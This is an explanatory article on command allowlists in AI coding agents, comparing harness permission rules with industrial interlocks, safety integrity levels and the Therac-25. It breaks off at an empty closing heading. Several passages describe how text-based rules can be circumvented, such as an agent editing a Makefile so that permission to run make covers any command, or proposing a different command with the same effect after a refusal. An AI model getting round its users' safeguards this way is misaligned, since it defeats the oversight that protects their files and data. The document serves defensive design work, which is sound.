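# Command allowlists and what AI agents' commands actually do

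## How an agent's command is checked and run

A command allowlist is a list of commands that an AI agent may run on a computer without first asking a person. It usually comes with a list of commands the agent must ask about and a list of commands it may not run at all. These lists are standard in coding agents, products in which a language model edits files, runs programs and reads the results while working on a programming task. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google all have them, and users rely on them to keep an agent from deleting the wrong files or sending private data elsewhere.

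In this field, an "agent" is a language model that runs in a loop, proposing an action, receiving the result, and proposing the next action. The model produces only text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, checks each proposed action and then carries it out or refuses. Command lists are part of the harness. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that the harness enforces the permission rules, and that written instructions to the model change what it tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. A rule therefore still applies when the model has misunderstood its task.

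A command allowlist checks commands as the agent writes them, but its owner cares about what they do on the machine. Several other programs act between the written command and its effects, as even one ordinary command shows.

### From proposal to changed file

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a JavaScript project, and the agent, having edited a file, wants to run the project's tests. The model emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies parameters for it. The tool here is Bash, which takes its name from a widely used shell. Its main parameter is the command text, the string `npm test`. (npm is a package manager for JavaScript, and `npm test` starts whatever tests the project's authors have set up.)

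Before anything runs on the machine, Claude Code compares the text of the call with the user's rules. One line can hold several commands joined by operators such as `&&`, so Claude Code splits the line and checks each part. It also strips certain wrappers, such as `timeout`, which runs another program with a time limit, so a rule for `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls` and `grep`, that need no approval. `npm test` is not in that set, and this developer has no rule for it. If the session is in Manual mode, the developer now gets a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in this mode stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network.

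The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and four possible answers. The developer can say yes, no, or yes with a switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the developer's place. The fourth answer is yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`, which saves an allow rule in a settings file at the root of the repository. The rule applies to every later session there. The star matches any text, so one click permits every command line that begins with `npm test`.

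Once the developer agrees, the harness passes the command text to the shell, the program that interprets a line of text and starts other programs. The shell splits the line into words, fills in any variables or wildcards (this line has none), and searches a list of directories for a program file named `npm`. It then starts that program with the argument `test` by making a system call, which is a request to the operating system. Programs need system calls for nearly everything that reaches beyond their own memory, such as starting another program, opening or deleting a file, or connecting to another computer.

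npm now reads `package.json`, a file in the project directory, finds the line that the project's authors wrote under "test", and starts a second shell to run that line. Typically the line names a test runner, which loads the project's code and starts further processes to execute the tests. Every one of these programs makes system calls of its own. Most of them open files to read. Some write a cache, a coverage report or a few temporary files, and a test may well connect to a local database and insert rows. These are the command's effects: changes to, or disclosures from, files, processes, networks or remote services. When the last program exits, the harness collects whatever the programs printed and returns it to the model as the result of the tool call.

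The rule check examines only the text of the command, which for `npm test` is eight characters. Everything else that determines what the command does is part of the machine's state, including the contents of `package.json`, the test files, the installed packages and the current settings.

### What a rule can be about

A rule could take hold of this chain at the text, at the program that starts, or at the effect.

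Claude Code's Bash rules match the text of a command. The rule `Bash(ls *)` covers `ls` with any options. Because the pattern has a space before the star, it does not cover `lsof`, an unrelated program whose name begins with the same letters. Without the space, the rule covers both. Anthropic says a deny or ask rule catches the form of a command that Claude usually writes but "isn't a security boundary around the program", since other text can start the same program.

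Other harnesses have rules that identify the program more directly. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a shell rule such as `Shell(git)` names what Cursor defines as the first token of the command line, which is normally the program. Codex compares more than the first word. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it treats a command as a list of arguments, similar to the list passed to `execvp`, a standard Unix library function for starting programs. A rule for viewing pull requests through GitHub's command-line client reads `["gh", "pr", "view"]` and matches any command whose list begins with exactly those words. Using a list avoids some problems with spaces and quotation marks. It also lets an administrator write rules about kinds of program. For example, a sample configuration from OpenAI prompts for approval whenever the program to start is itself a shell.

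Neither design checks much beyond the initial command. According to OpenAI, Codex makes the comparison when it considers a command to run, before npm has opened `package.json` or started anything. The rule is therefore checked against npm with the argument `test`, before the test runner and its child processes start. A program's name also doesn't determine what the program will do. Git can display a project's history or discard it, and Cursor's `Shell(git)` permits every git subcommand.

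A rule about effects might instead forbid writes outside the project directory, whichever program attempts them and whatever command text started that program. The harness cannot enforce such a rule by reading a command. That takes a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the files and networks a program and its child processes can reach. Anthropic directs users to sandboxing for enforcement "that doesn't depend on the command text".

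### Allow, ask and deny

Rules come in three types. An allow rule lets a matching call run without approval, an ask rule sends it to a person, and a deny rule refuses it. These rules can conflict when one call matches several of them, which soon happens once patterns contain wildcards.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command to `aws`, the command-line client for Amazon's cloud, overrides the narrower allow rule `Bash(aws s3 ls)`. A user therefore cannot ban all `aws` commands and make an exception for listing files. The closest alternative in Manual mode is to allow the listing command and have Claude Code ask for approval before running the others.

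Claude Code runs a compound command without a prompt only if every part qualifies, but a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, even one nested inside another command. Claude Code does not treat a command as read-only if it cannot fully parse it, and it always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters.

Anthropic notes that deny rules block calls even in `bypassPermissions` mode, where allow rules have no effect because nearly everything runs without a prompt. Users can add hooks, which are their own scripts that examine a tool call before it runs, but a hook's approval does not cancel a deny or ask rule. However, a mod, a kind of extension that the user installs, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the user has not logged in through a Team or Enterprise account.

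Codex reaches similar results in a different way. Its verdicts are `allow`, `prompt` and `forbidden`, and the strictest one wins when several rules match. "Allow" has a different meaning in Codex, which normally works inside a sandbox and uses its rules to govern what may run outside it. An allow rule is therefore a deliberate exception to the sandbox. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two such rules from the company's internal use, both for commands that only inspect things. One lets the agent view and list pull requests on GitHub. The other permits the `get`, `describe` and `logs` subcommands of `kubectl`, the client for Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters of servers. Codex also lets the writer of a rule attach examples of commands that should and should not match. It tests the rule against them when it loads the rule, which catches some mistakes before the rule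 is used.

Gemini CLI has `allow`, `deny` and `ask_user`, and neither strictness nor order decides between them. Every rule carries a number, and the matching rule with the highest number wins. A narrow allow rule can therefore override a broad deny rule if its owner ranks it higher, which gives exactly the exception that Claude Code rules out. Google's *Policy engine* has the formula:

final priority = tier base + (rule's priority ÷ 1000)

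The rule's own priority runs from 0 to 999, so the second term always stays below one. The tier bases are whole numbers that depend on who wrote the rule, with administrators above users and users above the built-in defaults, so an administrator's lowest-ranked rule beats a user's highest-ranked one. As a result, nobody can tell what a Gemini CLI rule does without knowing the priorities of all the other rules that match the same call. Lyalin and Mullen (2026), in *An important update*, announced that from 18 June Google would stop serving Gemini CLI to free, Pro and Ultra users, who were to move to a successor, Antigravity CLI. Users with enterprise licences or paid API keys would keep their access.

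According to Docker's *Permissions*, its agent uses another order, checking deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, so an allow rule overrides an ask rule. Applying two small sets of rules to `npm test` shows the differences.

| Harness | How it settles a conflict | Ask about all `npm` commands, allow `npm test` | Deny all `npm` commands, allow `npm test` |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
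| Claude Code | deny, then ask, then allow | asks | blocks |
| Codex (outside its sandbox) | strictest verdict | asks | blocks |
| Gemini CLI | highest number | depends on the numbers | depends on the numbers |
| Docker's agent | deny, then allow, then ask | runs | blocks |

A team that copies its list from one product to another may thus get different behaviour from the same intentions.

### Tool calls other than shell commands

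Agents also read files, edit them, fetch web pages and call outside services, using a separate tool for each. Under the defaults in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, reading files needs no approval, but editing them or running shell commands does. Choosing "don't ask again" approves file edits until the session ends, but approves a shell command permanently for that project.

Rules for these tools match the tool's name, its parameters, or both. `Read(./.env)` applies to one file, where developers often keep passwords, and `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` applies to one website. A rule with only a tool's name covers every use of that tool. In both Claude Code and Gemini CLI, a deny rule of this kind hides the tool from the model. Gemini CLI can also convert a call's arguments to a JSON string and test that string against a pattern. Its shell rules are shorthand for this.

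A parameter rule for a file tool comes close to being a rule about the effect, because Claude Code itself opens the file at the requested path. If the path runs through a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another location, Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it leads to. An allow rule must match both, but a deny rule needs to match only one. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the place the check approved. The protection is weaker when a separate program reads the file, because deny rules for files also cover shell commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file on its own.

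Claude Code can also match other parameters by value. `Agent(model:opus)`, for example, matches a request to start a subordinate agent on Opus. Anthropic allows this only in deny and ask rules, because one acceptable parameter value does not establish that the whole call is safe. The match is literal, and a parameter that the model leaves out never matches. The method is not available for a tool's main parameter, such as the path for a file tool, the address for a web fetch or the command text for Bash. Users have to write the tool's ordinary rules for those. Claude Code ignores a Bash rule of this form and displays a warning at startup because, Anthropic explains, a compound command could get round it. Unlike a file path or a model name, command text is a small program in the shell's language, so matching it takes the special treatment of operators and wrappers that Bash rules receive.

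Agents can also use tools from outside services, many of which connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a separate program, an MCP server, offers tools to an agent. Claude Code matches these tools mainly by name, so `mcp__github__get_*` covers every tool whose name begins with `get_` on a server named `github`. The name doesn't guarantee that a tool only fetches data, since that depends on whoever wrote the server. Gemini CLI can match on a hint that a tool is read-only, but that hint also comes from the tool. Claude Code does require an allow rule with a wildcard to name the server, and it skips an allow rule that would cover the tools of every server.

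### Why not simply ask

These checks exist because a person who has to approve every action wears out. Anthropic conceded in announcing *Auto mode for Claude Code* that nobody can start a long task and walk away when every file write and shell command needs approval. People who stay at the keyboard soon stop reading the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. As evidence, people usually cite Anthropic's figure that users accept 93% of permission prompts, from its 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic attributes the number to its telemetry and adds that people pay less attention to each approval as they see more of them.

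Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless and should be approved. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This gap is more informative than the approval rate alone, but it is still only suggestive, because a plan, unlike `npm test`, leaves room for disagreement about taste and direction.

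Anthropic's better evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew it only as a coding study. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were paid to work in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer working on a production system might look harder. People who click through prompts quickly also reach the fiftieth sooner than careful readers, so some of the decline may come from differences in who got that far. Anthropic also published the numbers to justify replacing the prompts with its own product. Even with generous allowance for these limits, a check that misses six dangerous commands in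 seven is weak.

Command rules are meant to handle routine cases without asking the user, so that the few remaining prompts get real attention, but the rules users write are often broad. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for Bash by hand. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% with rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which it regards as practically equivalent because Python can do nearly anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions start in `bypassPermissions` mode.

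Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. In this mode, ask, deny and narrow allow rules still apply before the second model reviews a call. Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules while auto mode is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip that review. To do this, it needs its own list of rules that amount to permission for anything, and Anthropic acknowledges that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

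## Industrial interlocks and command rules compared

Machine builders have long had to prevent dangerous actions without relying on the operator's attention, and they use interlocks to do so. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 14119, 2024), which covers interlocks on machine guards, defines an interlock as a mechanical, electrical or other device that serves "to prevent the operation of hazardous machine functions under specified conditions". The usual condition is an open guard. For example, a microwave oven will not heat while its door is open.

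Like interlocks, command rules can stop an action before it happens, whatever the agent was trying to do. But a command rule responds to a written description of the action, whereas an interlock on a guard door responds to whether the door is open.

### Alarms, procedures, emergency stops and permissives

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, classifies signals and warnings as "information for use", a protective measure that consists of communication with the user (ISO, 2010). An alarm leaves the machine running, so it protects people only if someone notices it and acts.

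A procedure is a rule that people are expected to follow. ISO lists safe working procedures, supervision and permit-to-work systems among the measures that a machine's user takes, and says that the designer's measures are usually more effective. An instruction telling an agent to leave the production database alone is a procedure in this sense.

A person triggers an emergency stop with a single action, such as pressing a red button, to avert a hazard or reduce an existing one. The standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, whose British edition is BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), exempts machines where a stop would not reduce the risk. A developer can similarly interrupt an agent's running command from the keyboard, but a program can delete a directory before anyone reaches the key.

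A permissive is a condition that must hold before a machine can start. *Difference between Permissive and interlock?*, an explanation on an instrumentation forum, gives the example of a compressor that needs enough suction pressure to start. If the pressure is only a permissive, the compressor keeps running when the pressure later drops. An interlock on the same pressure would also shut the compressor down.

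Engineers often use these words more loosely. The glossary of AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives several senses of "interlock", including an automatic response to a process condition outside its limits and a device that proves the physical state of a required condition to the safety circuit. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communication, uses the word in its specification for subsea equipment for a kind of permissive that blocks operator commands that might be undesirable, or merely warns about them. An operator with a high enough access level may be able to override it. A command rule fits this description better than ISO's because it applies before a command runs, it can block the command or require confirmation, and its owner can override it.

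### A guard door, step by step

Suppose a metal-cutting machine has a hinged door in front of its spinning tool. A shaped metal tongue sits on the door, and a position switch sits on the frame. Closing the door pushes the tongue into the switch, which closes an electrical contact. Together they form the sensor. (ISO 14119 calls the tongue the "actuator", a word that many control engineers reserve for the part at the other end of the chain, which starts or stops the machine.)

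The signal from the contact goes to the logic, which may be a simple relay or a safety controller, a small computer used only for this purpose. The logic controls a contactor, a heavy-duty switch between the motor and its power supply, and lets the motor run only while the signal is present. If someone opens the door while the tool is turning, the signal disappears, the contactor cuts the power and the tool stops. Closing the door allows the machine to run again, but under the definition in ISO 12100 it does not by itself restart the machine, so the operator has to press the start button.

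A heavy tool may spin for several seconds after the motor loses power. Such machines also need guard locking, which holds the door shut until the risk has passed.

Designers also decide what happens when a part fails. In this circuit, the machine can run only while the logic receives a permission signal. A broken cable, a loose plug or a dead power supply removes the signal just as an open door does, so the machine stops. But a fault such as a contact stuck closed lets the signal through with the door open. ISO calls this a failure to danger, a malfunction that increases the risk.

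ISO 14119 describes two features that help here. With direct opening action, the door's movement forces the contact apart through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. Automatic monitoring triggers a reaction when a component is losing its ability to do its job. Monitoring can miss faults, and the standard has an annex on circuits that connect several switches in series, where one fault can stay hidden.

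The switch responds to the position of the door, regardless of who opened it or whether the instruction to start came from a button, a program or a language model.

### How often an interlock may fail

No interlock works every time, so safety engineers set a target for how often it may fail. The basic standard for electrical and electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers functional safety, which IEC (2022) defines as the part of overall safety that depends on a system "operating correctly in response to its inputs". The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. For a safety function that is rarely needed, the measure is the average probability of a dangerous failure when the function is needed (PFDavg).

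At SIL 2, the average probability that the function fails when the machine needs it (PFDavg) must be between 0.001 and 0.01, so the function reduces the risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Each step up the scale makes the limits ten times stricter.

Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, give the formula for a function with a single component:

PFDavg ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices when they occur, and T is the time between proof tests, the periodic checks for these failures. The division by two comes from assuming that a fault appears, on average, halfway between two tests. The approximation holds when λ × T is below about 0.1.

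In the example, λ is 1.6 failures per million hours. With a test every year, or 8,760 hours, PFDavg is 0.0000016 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.007, which meets SIL 2. If the plant tests only every two years, PFDavg doubles to 0.014 and the function drops to SIL 1, although the equipment is the same. With ten years between tests, PFDavg is 0.07.

Those figures hold only if each test finds every hidden fault. A test that operates a valve without checking that it closes fully will miss some faults, which then accumulate. For a more reliable component tested yearly, Green and Bell calculate a PFDavg of 0.00044 if the tests find every fault. If the tests find only half, it is 0.0024 by the tenth year, more than five times as high.

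Engineers estimate λ from experience with many similar devices. Green and Bell give the example of 750 devices that operate for ten years in the same conditions and have 14 dangerous failures, a rate of 0.21 per million hours.

The whole calculation also assumes that designers have already listed the hazards. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work of the International Labour Organization, designers can determine the required safety functions and their SILs once they have carried out a hazard and risk analysis. For machinery, ISO 12100 requires designers to first determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and choose protective measures. A SIL belongs to one safety function, which addresses the hazards its designers had in mind. If they overlooked a toxic vapour that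 escapes when the door opens, a door interlock can meet SIL 2 without protecting anyone from the vapour.

Command rules have no such figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could obtain one. The λ in the formula describes hardware that breaks at random. A rule does not wear out, and `Bash(npm test *)` will match the same strings in three years as it does today. Its faults are present from the start or appear when something else on the machine changes. In ISO 12100, the definition of failure, the end of an item's ability to do its job, does not apply to items that consist only of software. Someone could count how often a rule lets a harmful command through, but the result would depend on which commands the agent proposes. Those change with the task, the model and any attacker who can influence what the agent reads, so there is no equivalent of 750 devices in the same conditions. The nearest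 thing to a proof test is Codex's check of a rule against its author's examples, which cover only cases the author thought of.

The approval prompt, at least, has been measured. The share of Anthropic's testers who did not refuse the planted dangerous command gives a probability of failure on demand of about 0.86. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires less than 0.1, and the experiment's limitations are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

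### Feature by feature

The table compares the guard-door interlock with a rule on an agent's shell commands.

| Feature | Guard-door interlock | Command rule |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| What it senses | The position of the door | The text of a proposed command |
| When it acts | Before the start and throughout operation | Once, before the command starts |
| What enforces it | Switch, safety logic and contactor | The harness |
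| State on failure | Loss of signal stops the machine, but a stuck contact can leave it running | A command that no allow rule matches usually leads to a prompt, but a deny rule that misses its target blocks nothing |
| Independence from the controller | Can be a separate circuit from the one that runs the machine | Outside the model, but inside the program that carries out the model's requests |
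| Can designers list the hazards? | Largely, for a machine with fixed functions | Only in part, because a shell can start any installed program |
| Can engineers estimate how often it fails? | Yes, from failure rates and test intervals | Not by any comparable method |

Both safeguards are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, unlike safeguards that consist of a trained model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for fixed rules around agents, which it calls symbolic guardrails. It reports that training a model to act safely makes unsafe actions less likely but cannot guarantee that they never occur. A fixed rule can give a guarantee, but only about what it checks. A command rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, even if the command has a different effect the next time it runs.

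Allow and deny rules fail differently, which the entry on failure doesn't show. A guard-door circuit needs a positive signal before the machine can run, and without it the machine stops. An allowlist in Manual mode is similar, because a command that matches no rule goes to a person. A missing or misspelt allow rule therefore only causes an unnecessary prompt. A misspelt deny rule doesn't block the command it was meant to block and gives no sign of the failure, like a warning lamp with a dead bulb. An allow rule that is too broad is also dangerous, like a switch that signals a closed door when the door is partly open.

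The harness is independent of the model in that no argument from the model can make it skip a deny rule, just as nothing an operator says can close a door switch. But the door switch senses the machine directly, whereas the harness has only the command text, which the model supplies, and doesn't measure what the command does.

The entry on hazards is the hardest to improve. A milling machine can cut, crush and eject metal, and its designer can consider these hazards one at a time. An agent's user can also list unwanted effects, such as the loss of a repository or the disclosure of a password, but a command rule needs a list of commands, which is different and much longer. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a product that checks tool calls against patterns, and notes that the product's coverage and precision depend on the policy the user supplies.

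In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose starting from the hazards instead. They borrow System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for hazards in how a system's parts control one another. An analyst would apply it to an agent's workflow, derive safety requirements, and turn those into enforceable specifications for where data may flow and the order in which the agent may use its tools. This would give command rules something like the hazard list that IEC 61508 relies on. However, this is a proposal, and the analyst would still have to think of the hazards.

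### Agents that operate machines with interlocks

Some AI agents already operate equipment that has interlocks. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a language-model agent that runs a magnetron sputtering system, a machine that coats surfaces with very thin layers of material. The agent has no safety logic of its own. A licence setting determines whether its server starts, and the capability tier of its access key limits which commands it may send. Two ceilings for the whole installation can lower that tier, and the control software checks every incoming command against the tier again. These four controls resemble command rules. Beneath them, the software thread that drives the hardware enforces the same interlocks on commands from the agent and from the human operator's control panels.

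The builders have not tested this design against deliberate attempts to break it. Its safety layer also has no model of the coating process, so a recipe can satisfy every interlock and still produce a useless mirror. The researchers therefore judge the result separately. Similarly, interlocks on an agent's actions could prevent certain kinds of damage without establishing that the agent did the right work.

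*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) gives similar advice for research instruments. Designers should not rely on the agent to respect physical limits, so the tool should enforce any limit that neither the instrument's firmware nor its control library enforces. The paper also recommends against having the agent move motors, work shutters and collect data through separate calls. A single tool that performs the whole sequence gives the agent fewer chances to leave a shutter open at the wrong moment.

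Research on software agents puts the checks one step earlier. *AgentWall* (2026), for example, describes a layer that intercepts tool calls, file operations and shell commands before they reach the host computer. None of these works claims that a rule about command text is an interlock in ISO's sense. The comparison is an analogy, and two episodes from the history of machine safety test it in different ways.

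### What happened when software replaced interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, documented six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which led to deaths and serious injuries. The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it could kill the patient.

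An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL did not reproduce all of them in the Therac-25 and left more of the checking to software, which ran on the same computer that controlled treatment. According to the university course page *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the first safety analysis did not include that software, although safety depended almost entirely on it.

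Leveson and Turner traced the last overdose to a counter. The software checked the turntable's position only when a variable was not zero, and it added one to that variable on every pass through a setup routine. The variable could hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed a certain button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

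Another programming error, which led to two overdoses in Texas, also existed in the Therac-20. It was only a nuisance there because independent circuits kept the beam off. Since the same error was present in a machine with hardware interlocks and in one without them, the two machines provide something close to a controlled comparison, which is rare in accident investigations.

In February 1987 AECL announced changes that included corrected software and a hardware shutdown circuit. The circuit detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse, so it limits the harm after the hazard has begun. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. Its designers did not have to list those errors in advance, because the circuit measures radiation whatever the cause.

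A harness applies command rules outside the model, which is an advantage over the Therac-25, whose checks shared a computer and its memory with the control functions they were supposed to monitor. But if a coding agent has no other limits, then as with the Therac-25, nothing measures the effect of its commands. If the rules allow a harmful command, no equivalent of the radiation detector would catch it.

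Leveson and Turner also caution against drawing too much from the Therac-25's programming errors. They regard the case as unusual, because most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit or mishandle some condition or system state. Command rules can have the same flaw. A rule that permits `npm test` can work as its author specified and still let an agent run something else after someone changes the test script in `package.json`.

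Hardware interlocks are not a settled answer in industry either. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective published decades after the accidents, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

### What happens when a safeguard gets in the way

A well-designed interlock can still fail to protect people if those who work with it disable it. ISO 14119 calls this defeat and lists objects people use to do it, including screws, needles, coins, keys, adhesive tape, string and wire. An operator who tapes a spare tongue into the door switch can run the machine with the door open.

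In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), a study for Germany's statutory accident insurers, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 occupational safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. The study's best-known result, reported in *Machine safety* (2012) in KANBrief, a newsletter on safety standards, is that around 37% of protective devices had been defeated at some time, temporarily or permanently. The problem extended to fairly new machines. The percentage is an average of experts' estimates, not a count of devices, so the evidence supports only "about a third".

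A later survey by the insurers' research institute found that people tamper with more than a quarter of all machines, some of them permanently. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news report from a French occupational-risk organisation, says the institute linked tampering to about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal, and found that managers mostly tolerated it. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the German insurers, recruited the survey's 839 participants between late 2019 and the summer of 2022 at trade fairs and seminars and through journals and social media advertising. These methods may have attracted people with a particular interest in the subject. The results do not show that tampering has declined since 2006, because the earlier figure concerns protective devices and the later one concerns machines.

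The German sources agree on the main reason people defeat safeguards. According to KANBrief, they often do so because the machine offers no safe way to set it up, adjust it or find a fault. DGUV's account of the 2006 project reports that some maintenance tasks are impossible without bypassing a protective device. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) adds that workers experience a safeguard as harassment when it does not suit how they operate the machine. ISO 14119 therefore has a chapter on reducing the motivation to defeat interlocks. It starts with system design and treats obstacles to tampering as additional measures, such as a switch that accepts only one of more than 1,000 differently coded tongues.

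Writing very broad allow rules or starting sessions in `bypassPermissions` mode resembles defeating a machine's door interlock with tape. No survey has established that users of coding agents do this to escape tiresome prompts, and some probably work in disposable virtual machines where the risk is small. But the incentive is the same as in the factory, and bypassing the check is easier. A machine operator needs tape, which stays visible on the door, whereas a developer can choose an option that the product itself offers, and colleagues who open the project later may never look at the settings file.

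The factory remedy partly carries over to agents. A milling machine can have a setup mode in which the tool turns slowly while the door is open, so the fitter no longer needs to defeat the interlock with tape. Similarly, a sandbox or a disposable copy of the project can let an agent run commands without asking and do little damage.

The analogy also fails because a milling machine with its door open stays off, while an agent can try another command. When a harness refuses a command, it returns the refusal to the model, and the agent still has an unfinished task. The agent may then propose a different command with the same effect, even if no one intended to get around the rule. Machine designers need to consider what an operator might do to an interlock, but the author of a command rule has to consider both the user and the agent, which can produce new commands much faster than a person can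 revise the list.

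## Why one command can have different effects

The same command can do different things on different occasions, but a rule that matches only the command's text treats it the same way every time. This is a problem even when the agent never tries to get around a refusal.

### The argument

By definition, a text rule's verdict depends only on the command text, so the same text always gets the same verdict.

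A command's effect e(t, s) depends on its text t and the state s in which it runs. The state includes files, settings, credentials, and data on remote servers.

The remaining premise is that some command text t has a harmless effect e(t, s₁) in one state and a harmful effect e(t, s₂) in another, where both states can occur on a developer's machine.

So no text rule is right in both states. If r(t) is "allow", the command runs in s₂, where it is harmful, which is a false allow. If r(t) is "deny", the harness stops the command in s₁, where it is harmless, which is a false block.

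A better pattern, a more careful parser or a language model doesn't help if it receives only the command's text. An ask rule, which leaves the decision to a person, has the same limit if that person reads only the command. Someone who opens the project's files before answering can do better, because their decision also depends on part of the state.

Only the last premise is empirical. Anyone defending a text rule has to show that this premise is false for the commands on the list, or accept that the rule will sometimes be wrong.

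### Two projects and one build command

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to remove build artifacts and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The program `make` builds software by following instructions in a file named `Makefile`, where each named group of instructions is called a target. The command runs the `clean` target and, if that succeeds, builds the project.

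In one project, `make clean` deletes `build/`, a directory of compiled files that the second `make` creates again. In the other, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the repository's history, so the second `make` has nothing to compile. The developer can recover any work already copied to another machine, but loses anything more recent.

Claude Code would check `make clean` and `make` separately, but each string is the same in both projects, so its rules cannot tell the projects apart. Programmers regard `make clean` as safe because, by convention, the target removes only what a build can recreate. But `make` runs whatever commands the Makefile lists under `clean`, without enforcing that convention.

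A `clean` target can be harmful without an attacker's involvement. The author could write the wrong directory name, or rearrange the project and forget to update the target. The agent may also have edited the `Makefile` earlier. If a user lets an agent edit files and run `make` without approval, the agent can put any command under `clean` and run it, so permission to run `make` amounts to permission to run almost anything.

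Wu and colleagues tested automated approvers on pairs of projects that differed only in hidden code of this kind. Approvers given only text tended to block the commands in both projects or in neither.

Whether a command should be allowed depends on the user's request as well as the command's text and the state of the system. Deleting a particular directory can be exactly what the user requested in one task and serious damage in another, but a command rule doesn't take the request into account.

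### Where the variation comes from

The contents of a `Makefile` are one of several things that can change what a command does. Anthropic's documentation is a good guide to the others because it lists cases where Claude Code asks for approval in Manual mode even though the command uses only programs from its read-only set.

A command's effect can also depend on settings and hooks that users rarely see. A Git hook is a script that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before a commit. Claude Code asks for approval when a command changes to a different directory and then runs `git`, because running Git there can execute that directory's hooks. A repository can also include permission settings for Claude Code. Its allow rules take effect only after the user accepts a trust dialog for the folder, which lists them. Its deny and ask rules apply without that step, since they only restrict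 the agent.

When a command contains an unquoted wildcard such as `*`, the shell replaces it with the names of matching files before the program starts. If one of those names looks like an option, the program may treat it as one. Claude Code therefore asks for permission when a wildcard appears with programs such as `find`, `sort` or `git`, some of whose options write files or run other programs. It runs `ls *.ts` without asking, because `ls` has no option that changes anything.

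The current directory affects which files a command acts on, because most commands use relative paths. `rm -r build` deletes a different directory depending on where it runs. Claude Code asks for permission when a command changes directory and then redirects output to a file whose location it cannot determine.

Environment variables are named values that a program receives from whatever started it. One of them, `PATH`, lists the directories the shell searches for programs, so changing it can make `ls` start a different program. A command that sets `PATH` triggers an approval prompt even if the rest of it only reads data. Environment variables often contain passwords, and some forms of `ps`, which lists running programs, print them. The same `ps` command can therefore be harmless on one machine and reveal a password when run on another.

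A command's effect can depend on remote data, which can change without anything happening on the developer's machine. A web address can redirect to another site, and its owner can change the destination at any time. An unpinned package installation fetches whatever version the package server currently offers. The `docker` command, which runs programs in isolated containers, relies on a background service called a daemon. Claude Code prompts if an option directs the command to a different daemon, which may be on another computer.

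The credentials a command uses determine what a remote service will let it do, and running the command can also leak them. On Windows, opening a file on a network path can send the user's credentials to the computer named in the path, so Claude Code asks the user about such paths even for commands that only read.

In most of these cases, Claude Code prompts the user when the command's text suggests that the state could matter. It also checks some state directly. For example, it doesn't prompt for a `cd` command if the target is the directory the session is already in. A rule can be accurate for effects that depend only on the state it has access to, but someone has to notice each dependency first. Anthropic is still adding checks, and part of the one for `ps` requires version 2.1.290 or later.

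### Credentials and the confused deputy

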